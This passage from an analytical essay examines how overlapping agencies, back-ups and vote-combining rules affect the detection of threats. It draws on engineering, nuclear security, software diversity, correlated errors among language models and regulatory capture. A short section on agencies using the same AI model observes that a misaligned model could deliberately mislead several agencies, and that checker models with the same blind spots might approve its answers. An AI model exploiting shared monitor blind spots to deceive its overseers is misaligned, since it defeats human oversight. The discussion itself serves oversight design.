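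Von Neumann also saw that some component has to count the votes, and that a system with a single output cannot be more reliable than the component that produces it. If the three machines each err 20 per cent of the time and the vote counter reverses the majority result 5 per cent of the time, the final answer is wrong 14.4 per cent of the time. Even with perfect machines, it would be wrong 5 per cent of the time. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying every message on a large bundle of lines, so that no single component gave the final answer. Aircraft designers have not managed this completely. According to a report to the American regulator, quoted by Downer, some of the mechanisms that manage redundant parts "just have to work correctly". When several agencies report to one minister who alone can act, the minister is in the same position as the vote counter.

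### Buses, trains and rival planners

Bendor used public transport to test Landau's ideas. His study is the fourth volume of *Redundancy in Public Transit*, a University of California, Berkeley series that began with a volume by Landau, Chisholm and Webber (1980). The main early test of Landau's theory therefore came from his own circle, which is a reason to look closely at what the cases can support. Bendor, who published a book on the subject in 1985, expected overlapping services to be more reliable during disturbances, and rival planners to search harder for alternatives.

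He examined three metropolitan areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a separate rail district served overlapping routes. In Washington, D.C., one organisation ran both buses and trains. In Minneapolis-St. Paul, two regional agencies were promoting competing designs for a transit system that did not yet exist.

Landau would have predicted the Bay Area result. The bus agency went through two long strikes, and the rail district had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. The two organisations were almost completely independent, so a failure in one did not impair the other, and together they were more reliable than either was alone. The region had a harsher test in 1989, when the Loma Prieta earthquake closed the Bay Bridge. According to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy*, drivers switched to other bridges and many commuters to the parallel rail tunnel under the bay, which had a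 huge amount of unused capacity. Before the earthquake, an efficiency reformer might well have considered that spare capacity wasteful.

Washington fit the theory less well. Its single system was more reliable than Bendor had expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative technical design. Reliable parts can evidently substitute for spare ones, at least against ordinary breakdowns. But the merged organisation's senior managers seem to have regarded finishing the railway as their real mission, and for several years they neglected an old and ailing bus system and the people who depended on it. Bendor found no clear evidence that the merger itself had saved money, although cutting bus routes that ran alongside the railway saved several million dollars a year.

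Those savings are what the redundancy had cost. Passengers could have used the parallel routes if the trains had stopped. By cutting them, Washington saved a definite sum each year but accepted a greater risk on some unknown day. The case does not settle whether that was a mistake.

In Minneapolis-St. Paul, the rivalry between the planners focused public attention on basic choices and gave the state legislature time to think about them. It also made the planners less likely to fix the outcome before they began. No participant had imagined the final design at the start, which is good evidence that the argument had changed people's minds. But the rivalry also became excessively personal, and Bendor suggested rules of due process for competing planners to keep this in check.

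These cases support Landau's argument about back-ups better than his argument about detecting error. Passengers can tell when a bus has not come, and those in the Bay Area used whichever service was running, so nobody had to settle a disagreement between the two. Only the Minnesota case involved conflicting judgements, and there the legislature had authority over both agencies and time to compare their proposals. None of the three areas had to deal with an agency that raised false alarms.

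### Two ways to be wrong

A relay is an electrically operated switch that can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) analysed circuits built from many such relays and specified that the relays must be arranged "in the proper manner". If two relays are side by side on parallel wires, current flows when either one closes, so the pair seldom fails to conduct but is more likely to conduct by mistake. If they are one after the other on the same wire, current flows only when both close, which reverses the two risks.

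The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz applied the same analysis to organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, start from the premise that everyone who makes decisions sometimes makes mistakes. A decision-maker may reject a good project or accept a bad one, and the structure of the organisation determines how these individual mistakes add up. They compared two structures, each with two evaluators:

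- In a *polyarchy*, either evaluator can accept a project. If one firm turns down an inventor, the inventor can try the other.
- In a *hierarchy*, both must accept it. A lower bureau passes the projects it likes to a higher bureau, which makes the final decision.

Let p be the probability that one evaluator accepts a given project. The hierarchy accepts it with probability p². The polyarchy rejects it only if both evaluators do, so the probability that it accepts is 1 − (1 − p)². The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is positive unless p is 0 or 1. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. For example, if each evaluator accepts 80 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones, the polyarchy accepts 96 per cent of the good and 19 per cent of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 64 per cent of the good and 1 per cent of the bad.

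Which structure does better depends on the projects. If good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, the polyarchy earns more whenever an evaluator's chances of accepting a good project and of accepting a bad one add up to less than 1. In the example they add up to 0.9, so the polyarchy has a slight advantage. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring the polyarchy were more plausible. But they were thinking of firms and products, and real threats may be far rarer than good business ideas. If only one project in 100 were good, the polyarchy in the example would do better only if a good project gained about 56 times as much as a bad one lost.

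The model also treats the evaluators as wanting the same thing and differing only in judgement. The political scientist Michael Ting has modelled agencies with aims of their own, which may behave quite differently. Sah and Stiglitz did recognise that people who submit projects will adapt to their evaluators and produce the kind of project likely to pass.

For a government watching for danger, the "project" is a decision to act on a warning. Rejecting a good project means missing a real threat, and accepting a bad one means acting on a false alarm. Landau's back-up argument deals with only one of these errors. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) extended Landau's theory to cover the other and used it to study how NASA, the American space agency, behaved before and after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

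NASA can err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one. Backup parts guard against mechanical failure, but extra offices may do good or harm, depending on how many must approve a launch. If all of them must approve, any one can stop the launch, so an unsafe launch is less likely and needless delay more likely. If approval from any one office is enough, adding an office makes an unsafe launch more likely, because managers who want to fly have another place to ask.

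Requiring unanimous agreement makes a system more cautious about launching, but less cautious if the same rule applies to halting a launch. If three offices must agree before anyone can stop a countdown, an office that sees a danger the other two miss can't stop it alone. We therefore learn little about a system's safety from hearing that it has "many checks" unless we also know what those checks can block.

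### Three agencies and three rules

Suppose that three agencies watch for the same threat. Each misses a real threat 20 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the cases where there is nothing to find. Their errors are independent. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the general formula for a group of n members that acts when at least k of them say yes. If each member says yes with probability p, the chance that the group acts is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

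C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n.

When a threat is real, each of the three agencies independently says yes with probability 0.8. If any one agency can trigger action, the system misses the threat only when all three miss it, and the chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. When there is no threat, each agency stays quiet with probability 0.9, so the chance that all three do is 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent. The system therefore raises a false alarm 27.1 per cent of the time.

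Requiring all three agencies to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. A false alarm happens only if all three are wrong at once, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. All three notice a real threat with a probability of 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, so the system misses 48.8 per cent of real threats. If only two of the three must agree, von Neumann's formula gives 10.4 per cent for misses and 2.8 per cent for false alarms.

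The last two columns of the table apply these rates to 1,000 suspicious cases, of which 10 are real threats.

| Rule for action | Real threats missed | False alarms when there is no threat | Alarms in 1,000 cases | Real threats among those alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency on its own | 20% | 10% | 107 | 8 |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 278 | 10 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 37 | 9 |
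| All three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 6 | 5 |

The agencies are equally competent in every row. Replacing one agency with three can cut a government's misses to one twenty-fifth of the original number or more than double them, depending on the rule for combining the agencies' judgements. We can therefore infer little from the number of agencies until we know that rule.

Adding more agencies does not by itself remove the problem. With five agencies of the same quality, acting on any one warning would produce false alarms in 41 per cent of the cases without a threat, and requiring unanimity would miss 67 per cent of real threats. More agencies do help if the rule changes with their number. When three of five must agree, misses fall to 5.8 per cent and false alarms to 0.9 per cent, both lower than when two of three must agree. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best threshold rises as the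 group grows, but by less than the number of added members. They also observe that a large enough group could avoid error almost entirely if evaluation cost nothing, but that real organisations stop well short of this because evaluators cost money and take time. Reaching agreement takes time too. If every member must brief every other member separately, three members need six briefings and ten need 90.

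In the example, each agency reports only yes or no, as in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where members cannot share everything they know. Agencies that compare their evidence could do better, because three weak suspicions may add up to a strong case even if none would have raised an alarm alone. But agencies that confer before deciding may come to share the same mistake, and the multiplication in the example assumes that their errors are independent.

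Real systems often have no explicit rule for combining what overlapping agencies find. Doran attributes much of the duplication in American government to congressional committees, which have overlapping responsibilities and gain influence by creating their own programmes. In his account, Congress does not usually weigh the merits of redundancy, and the overlap is accidental. Such a process is unlikely to have also produced a sensible way to combine the agencies' findings. In practice, how the findings are combined may depend on which agency has the legal power to act and whether it listens to the others.

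### When one of the errors cannot be undone

The right rule depends on how often threats are real and what each error costs. Sah and Stiglitz combine these into a single number, β. Adapted to warnings, with α for the share of cases that are real, M for the cost of a miss and F for the cost of a false alarm, it is

β = (1 − α)F / (αM)

A low β means that misses are the bigger worry. Sah and Stiglitz show that when β is below 1 and each member is more likely to miss a real threat than to raise a false alarm, the group should require no more than about half its members to agree. When β is above 1 and each member is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real threat, the group should require at least about half. A simple majority is best when β is exactly 1 and each member is equally likely to make either error.

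Their more exact condition gives a definite answer for the three agencies. If one suspicious case in 100 is real, the best rule is as follows:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 7 times as high | All three must agree |
| 7 to 250 times as high | Two of three must agree |
| 250 to 9,000 times as high | Any one can trigger action |
| More than 9,000 times as high | Act in every case, whatever the agencies say |

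If a miss is less than about a fifth as harmful as a false alarm, the best policy is never to act.

Even when missing a threat is 100 times worse than a false alarm, two agencies should have to agree before acting, because false alarms have far more opportunities to occur. Whether a catastrophic threat justifies acting on any warning depends on how much worse a miss is and how many more opportunities there are for false alarms, so people who argue that it does need to give rough estimates of both.

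When a threat may be irreversible, missing it is much worse relative to raising a false alarm. After a false alarm, the agencies can find out what misled them, compensate those harmed and adjust their methods, but nobody can do this after a miss that destroys a society's ability to respond. That is a good reason to set the threshold lower than an agency would for ordinary crime or pollution.

This does not make the harm from a miss infinite. If it were, the last row of the second table would always apply, and the government would treat every case as an attack without consulting anyone. False alarms can also do irreversible harm. Downer cites Scott Sagan's finding that false indications from safety devices and back-up systems in the American missile-warning apparatus nearly triggered nuclear wars. Each device was added to make the country safer, but was also another possible source of false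 signals. If the response to an alarm would itself be a catastrophe, a low threshold is more dangerous than a high one.

The harm done by a response matters as well as the harm done by the threat, so a government could use different rules for different responses. It could let any one agency impose a short pause that the others can lift, such as disconnecting a computer system for a day, and require two or three to agree before it destroys the system or prosecutes its operator. Destroying a system or prosecuting its operator on a false alarm does orders of magnitude more harm than a needless pause, so Sah and Stiglitz's condition will often give different thresholds. The short pause has to do little harm, though, because at the rates in the example, agencies would order 278 of them for every 10 real threats.

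### Alarms that nobody believes

All these calculations assume that people respond to an alarm whenever the rule requires it. If any one of the three agencies can raise the alarm, fewer than 4 alarms in 100 are real. If at least two must agree, about 24 in 100 are real, and if all three must agree, about 84. An official who has answered 20 alarms under the first rule has probably found that most or all were false, and may reasonably start waiting for confirmation before answering the next.

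A rule that responds to any one agency's warning can quickly lose its advantage if officials start to ignore alarms. If they answer every alarm, acting on any one warning stops 99.2 per cent of real threats, while requiring two warnings stops 89.6 per cent. If they ignore one in ten of the alarms raised under the one-warning rule, the share of threats it stops falls to about 89 per cent. If they ignore half, it falls below 50 per cent. Requiring two agencies to agree would then be safer, provided that officials still responded to the rarer alarms this produced.

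Aviation offers some evidence that experienced people discount warnings in this way. In January 1989 the pilots of a British Midland airliner shut down the working engine after the other had failed, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Downer reports that the vibration gauges showed which engine was healthy, but that the pilot disregarded them because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

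People may also disbelieve an alarm that has never been wrong if the event it reports seems impossible. Airlines used to teach pilots that an indication of failure in all four engines of a Boeing 747 meant faulty instruments, because they thought a real failure of all four was too unlikely to prepare for. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean, and the crew restarted them only after a long glide. The airlines were partly right, because when an event is rare enough, most reports of it will be false even if the instrument is good. But a new kind of threat will look just like such an event, so nobody may act on the first agency's report, even if that agency has a spotless record.

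## When do separate agencies fail together?

Three agencies that each miss 20 per cent of threats will together miss only 0.8 per cent, provided that any one of them can trigger action and that one agency's mistake does not make another's more likely. Agencies with separate budgets and directors may still miss the same threats because they search the same faulty database, hire people with the same training or believe the same mistaken report.

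### How much a small shared cause matters

Suppose that a tenth of each agency's misses come from a cause that affects all three at once. Each agency still misses 20 per cent of threats overall. In 2 per cent of cases the shared cause makes all three miss together. In the other 98 per cent, each agency misses independently with a probability of about 18.4 per cent, which keeps its own total at 20. The chance that all three miss a threat is then

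0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184³ ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 per cent, more than three times the figure for independent agencies. In general, if the shared cause strikes with probability c, and each of n agencies otherwise misses independently with probability q, they all miss with probability c + (1 − c)qⁿ. Adding agencies shrinks only the second term, so no number of them can bring the total below c.

| Number of agencies (any one can trigger action) | No shared cause | A tenth of misses have a shared cause | Half of misses have a shared cause |
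|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.02% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.00% | 10.0% |

If a government has five agencies that each miss one threat in five, and it assumes their misses are independent, it would expect all five to miss the same threat only once in 3,125. If a tenth of each agency's misses have a shared cause, all five would miss about one threat in 50. The government would then gain more by reducing the shared cause than by adding a sixth agency. With the shared cause halved, three agencies would together miss 1.6 per cent of threats, while any number of agencies would miss at least 2 per cent if the cause were left in place.

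The damage depends on the rule for combining the agencies' judgements. If two of the three must agree before anyone acts, the same shared cause raises misses only from 10.4 to 10.7 per cent. If all three must agree, misses fall from 48.8 to 46.7 per cent, because the agencies' errors fall on the same cases more often. Independence matters most when any one agency can trigger action, a rule people tend to favour when a miss would be catastrophic.

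### More guards at nuclear plants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three possible causes: hidden common-mode failures, shirking, and riskier behaviour by people who feel protected.

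Sagan illustrated common-mode failure with aircraft engines, an example Downer develops. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failed engine in ten explodes and destroys the aircraft. Adding engines makes it less likely that all fail, but more likely that one explodes. With these figures, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four. Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

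A guard who works for the attackers is like an engine that explodes. Sagan later collected cases of this kind with Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*. One is the murder of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister. In 1984, after her government's crackdown on Sikh separatists brought death threats, officials sent extra security personnel to her residence. That October she was killed by two of her guards, a long-standing bodyguard and one who had recently joined. The officer in charge of her security said afterwards that they had prepared for an attack from outside.

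Nuclear sites have the same weakness. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In a database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts. The database cannot include thefts that guards prevented, so that figure doesn't show that extra guards do more harm than good.

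Shirking means people do less because they expect others to do the work. Bunn and Sagan find it in the case of Nidal Hasan, an American army major who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing in front of colleagues for years, but officers at the Walter Reed army hospital, where he worked, knew he was about to move to Fort Hood and would soon be someone else's problem. The San Diego office of a counter-terrorism task force had found emails between Hasan and a suspected terrorist. It wanted an investigation, but the Washington office had jurisdiction and gave the case a lower priority. Each office believed the other was monitoring his later messages, but neither was. This last mistake had the same effect as shirking, though it was not strictly the same thing, since Bunn and Sagan attribute it to poor information systems and misunderstanding.

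Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking also contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. The crash is weaker evidence of shirking than the Hasan case, because 100 careful reviewers could also miss an error if they all relied on the same drawings. Norman also describes a problem that Sagan did not list. Dedicated workers defeat safeguards that slow them down, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

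People may also take more risks because they know a back-up exists. NASA had long known that the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, were unreliable. But each had a second seal behind it, and no failure had ever breached both. Downer suggests that this confidence contributed to the decision to launch *Challenger*. Similarly, managers at a nuclear site who feel secure may expand their riskier operations until the extra guards are no more than adequate.

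### Bunn's reply, and a simulation

Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan in the same issue of the journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He accepted that guards affect one another's performance, and added that a site that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork the existing guards or check recruits less carefully. But he pointed out that Sagan had shown only that extra guards might do harm, and that other effects work in the opposite direction.

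Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, so adding guards could make each one more effective. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that no insider acts alone. It is also less vulnerable to a traitor, who would be disastrous among five guards facing three attackers but would probably make little difference among 20.

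Bunn's most telling criticism was of Sagan's arithmetic. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a single guard is 75 per cent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 per cent of its previous level, or to 95 per cent in a milder version. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force, which fails only if every guard fails.

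| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each new guard multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | almost 100% |

In the first column, adding a third guard already lowers security, while in the last the site can keep hiring guards without losing any. Bunn considered multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think the guards become useless. But he had no data on how strong the effects are, and neither did Sagan. Bunn proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites, although guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

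In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. The simulated sites start with eight guards and need ten. Managers notice the gap and keep hiring until they believe the sites are secure or they run out of money. This works when hiring has no side effects. Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's three mechanisms, separately and in combination.

Only infiltration was enough on its own to make the policy backfire. Security rose at first but fell before it reached the target, and managers responded by hiring even more guards, some of whom were infiltrators. Shirking wasted so much effort that 20 guards did the work of 11, but it reduced security only when infiltration was also present. Riskier behaviour did not cause a backfire, but it used up any spare security, because managers kept adding risky facilities until the guards were only just sufficient.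 This left the sites exposed to infiltration.

Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-mode failure and shirking. I am more cautious, because the result depends heavily on curves that he chose without data. In his model, managers can properly supervise ten guards. When the force exceeds that limit by 20 per cent, the model raises the average chance of infiltration twentyfold, so it is not surprising that adding guards reduced security. The more useful finding is that security held up when supervision grew along with the guard force. This suggests that a government should not add overlapping agencies faster than it can vet and oversee them.

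The dispute was never settled. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a panel at Stanford, Sagan recalls that the exchange made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work existed on the subject. Nobody has shown that adding a second or third agency usually does harm. But its effect could be anywhere from a loss to the large gain that the formula predicts, and we can't tell from the formula where in that range it falls.

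### Programs that different people wrote

Sagan's guards shirk because they know about one another. Keeping the back-ups apart might prevent this, and software engineers have studied how well that works.

An identical back-up protects against a worn part but not against a mistake in the design. In June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course 39 seconds into its first flight. Downer explains that the guidance computer had produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down and passed control to its back-up. The back-up was identical, so it reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later.

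One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job, in the hope that the programs will fail independently. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs do fail independently. On average, pairs of programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. They still failed together far less often than a single program failed, so adding a second program helped, but much less than it would have if failures were independent.

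Two other researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, offered an explanation that does not require the teams to communicate or copy. Some inputs are simply harder to handle than others, and they tend to be hard for everybody. The same reasoning applies to agencies. Suppose that half of all threats are easy, and each agency misses 5 per cent of them, while the other half are hard, and each agency misses 35 per cent. Each agency still misses 20 per cent overall. For any particular threat, one agency's mistake has no effect on another's. Yet three agencies all miss

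(0.05³ + 0.35³) / 2 = 0.0215

or 2.15 per cent of threats, not 0.8 per cent. Nearly all of these are hard ones. The agencies share no database and no staff, and they nonetheless fail together almost three times as often as the simple formula predicts. A new kind of threat is likely to be hard for all of them.

Littlewood and Miller later showed how designers could use this. Suppose one agency misses 5 per cent of cyberattacks and 35 per cent of bribery attempts, and a second does the reverse. If the two kinds of threat are equally common, both agencies miss only 1.75 per cent of threats. Two independent agencies would both miss 4 per cent, and two with the same strengths and weaknesses would both miss 6.25 per cent. Deliberately different agencies can therefore do better than independent ones, which favours giving a second agency different methods and sources over making it a copy of the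 first.

Keeping agencies apart also has drawbacks. Salako and Strigini consider a manager who corrects an error in the instructions that all the teams are following. The correction removes one cause of shared failure but may spread a new misunderstanding to every team. Boeing decided against writing separate versions of the 777's application software because it judged that isolating the teams would impede communication. Salako and Strigini argue that partial separation may be best. Agencies that share warnings also have to choose how separate to remain.

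### Why independence is hard to show in advance

A government might ask for evidence that its own agencies are independent enough. Downer argues that such evidence is seldom available before a system has been in use for a long time. Engineers can test two parts together and count how often both fail, but joint failures of very reliable parts are too rare for any practical test to measure how often they happen.

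The numbers for agencies are less extreme but still discouraging. To be 95 per cent confident that three agencies would all miss the same threat no more than 0.8 per cent of the time, a government would need to run about 370 trials without a joint miss. The trials would also have to resemble the real threat, which is difficult if nobody has seen it yet.

Engineers often rely instead on making the parts different. But someone has to decide which differences matter, and Downer points out that any such list is finite. Designers with similar professional backgrounds tend to solve the same problem in similar ways, even when they never meet. They may also share an idea of what is normal. If every engine maker plans for birds weighing up to four pounds, a 20-pound swan will be a problem for all their engines, however different the designs. Agencies with different laws and methods could likewise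 share an assumption about what an attack looks like.

Even instruments that measure different things are not fully independent. An aircraft can find its altitude from air pressure, radar and satellite signals, and agreement among the three is good evidence, but severe buffeting or moisture might damage several of the instruments at once. Experiments suggest that using different designs makes a system safer than using identical ones, but less safe than it would be if the designs failed independently.

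Aviation regulators can do without proof that failures are independent because they have decades of accident records and insist that new aircraft closely resemble old ones. Downer thinks these records do more to keep flying safe than the reliability calculations do. Regulators of newer technologies have no such history and must rely more on the calculations. Agencies that watch for a misaligned AI are in the same position, so they should be suspicious of any very low estimate of their joint failure rate.

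### One mechanic, one contractor

Separate parts can also fail together because the same people look after them. Downer describes a Lockheed L-1011 airliner with three separate engines, all maintained by the same staff. The staff had refitted the oil lines on each engine without the rings that prevent leaks, and more than one engine failed in flight. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

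Companies that compete with each other can still rely on the same contractor. Meta and Google both disclosed test breaches in August and September 2026, and both had been running the tests with Irregular. A flaw in one contractor's methods could affect every company that hires it, so counting Meta's and Google's testing as two independent safeguards would overstate the protection. The shared contractor does not prove that the breaches had a shared cause, since each might have happened with any tester.

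The airlines' rule suggests having different contractors test different companies' systems, or having a second contractor check the first one's set-up. This would help less if the contractors used the same tools or had trained the same staff. It would also cost more, and it could make each contractor slower to learn from incidents at companies it does not serve.

### When every agency asks an AI

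Agencies increasingly have access to the same language models. A police analyst, a bank regulator and a network engineer may have different training and read different files, but if each asks the same model whether something looks suspicious, they may all repeat its mistakes. Using models from different companies helps only if those models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. Accurate models agree when they are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on the 71-model leaderboard,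 compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the 349-model leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

Part of this gap may come from the questions. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two strangers would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. But agreement also varied between pairs of models. Pairs from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more in their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An agency that picks the best available model may therefore get one whose mistakes closely match those of other agencies' models.

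The researchers also simulated a job market with a separate set of 20 models that had rated 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure does not measure error alone, but it does show that 20 separate decisions can offer far fewer than 20 independent chances. This matters to an official who hopes that at least one agency will take a warning seriously.

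*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a newer preprint, tested forecasting, which is closer to judging threats. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from competing companies, on 568 questions. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. The models' average correlation hardly changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

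If two agencies each miss a threat with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r, the probability that both miss it is p² + r × p(1 − p). For agencies that each miss 20 per cent of threats, this gives 4 per cent at a correlation of 0, about 7 per cent at 0.2, and about 16 per cent at 0.77, the average for the three models. Adding a second agency that followed its own model's advice would then reduce misses only from 20 to 16 per cent. This is a rough illustration, because the preprint measured the size of forecasting errors, not whether a model had missed a threat. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer models should be tested too, although the finding that more accurate models have more similar errors gives little reason to expect them to be more independent.

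People do not always follow a model's advice, and their own knowledge can restore some independence. This is more likely if analysts record their judgement before consulting a model, and if at least one agency keeps the staff and sources to reach a conclusion without a model. Agencies could also test whether candidate models make different mistakes, and accept a slightly less accurate one if it catches what the others miss.

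Using one model to check another needs care because both may make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own company. These errors were unintended, but a misaligned model that several agencies relied on could mislead all of them on purpose, and a checker with the same blind spots might approve its answers.

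## Are many decision centres harder to capture than one?

To capture a decision centre, a company, a political party or a criminal group may pay its officials, promise them jobs or supply most of the information they see. Capture is deliberate, unlike the mistakes that agencies may repeat because they consult the same language model. Few studies of polycentric governance have looked at whether having many centres makes capture harder, so most of the debate relies on theory and on evidence from other fields, especially banking.

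### Divided power, exit and rivals

Vincent Ostrom reads James Madison as describing separate bodies that check one another. These bodies also answer to different voters under different rules. An interest group that wants a federal law needs one majority in the House of Representatives and another in the Senate, and it needs a very different coalition if the president vetoes the bill. If the group wins the first contest but loses the next, the money it spent on the first is wasted.

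Ostrom considered the party bosses of the late nineteenth century as a test of this argument. A boss picked the candidates, ran their campaigns and expected the winners to obey him. If he controlled every office, he had turned a formally polycentric government into a monocentric one without changing its constitution. Bosses built strong organisations in several cities and states, but none controlled every decision centre in the country. Ostrom thought the bosses had caused substantial corruption, but voters could still use the centres outside a boss's control to pass reforms against him. This is an argument that a polycentric system can recover from capture, which is a more modest claim than that it prevents capture, and the history of one country is weak evidence for either.

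People who depend on a captured centre may also be able to leave it. If a town council starts selling planning permission to developers, residents can move to another town. If enough taxpayers leave, planning permission becomes less valuable and the council has less to gain from selling it.

Rivals and outside groups have their own reasons to expose a captured centre. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a regulator who may side with the industry but has to hold a hearing, where advocacy groups can get the proposed rule changed. How much this helps depends on how effective the groups are.

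All these arguments depend on somebody being honest, or at least having an interest in opposing the captor. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that separating regulators can help even if all of them are willing to collude with the firm. A regulator who finds damaging evidence can report it or hide it for a price. The government can reward regulators for reporting, but the reward must exceed the bribe.

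A simplified example shows how separating regulators can make the bribe smaller. Suppose a firm loses $10 million when regulators report one piece of evidence and a further $2 million when they report a second. A single regulator who has found one piece, and knows there is no other, can demand up to $10 million to hide it. Now suppose two regulators each look for one piece, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding one regulator's evidence is worth $10 million to the firm if the other regulator has nothing, but only $2 million if the other is about to report evidence. A regulator who wants to be sure the firm will accept can't ask for more than $2 million, so the government can outbid the firm with a much smaller reward.

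Laffont and Martimort limit their result to offers that the firm is certain to accept. A regulator willing to risk a refusal could ask for more. The regulators must also keep their findings from each other, since two who share them before approaching the firm can bargain as one. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) uses a different model, in which a second regulator reduces the profit a firm can make from its private information but also makes the use of resources less efficient.

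### Cheap targets and lenient regulators

Small decision centres may not be safe from capture. Madison argued in the tenth *Federalist* essay that a small society contains fewer competing interests, so one of them can more easily form a majority and oppress everyone else. A property developer who would need hundreds of votes in a national legislature may need only three on a five-member council.

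The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee examined this argument in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000). In their model, parties raise money from an interest group and spend it on winning over poorly informed voters. Local government is easier to capture if local voters are less well informed than national ones, or if local elections are less competitive. These conditions vary between districts, so they found no general answer to which level is easier to capture. Large electorates can also be vulnerable. Ostrom cites the view that once a constituency exceeds about 100,000 people, the cost of campaigning gives professional political machines an advantage.

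A captor may not need to corrupt anybody if it can choose its regulator. By 2007, two regulators were putting pressure on Countrywide Financial, a large American mortgage lender. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was looking harder at its property appraisals. The Federal Reserve had criticised its option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. Countrywide switched its legal form to a thrift, or savings bank, which moved it under the Office of Thrift Supervision. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) recount this in *Inconsistent Regulators*, drawing on the report of the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. They also found that which states banks chose to enter or move to was related to how lenient those states' examiners were.

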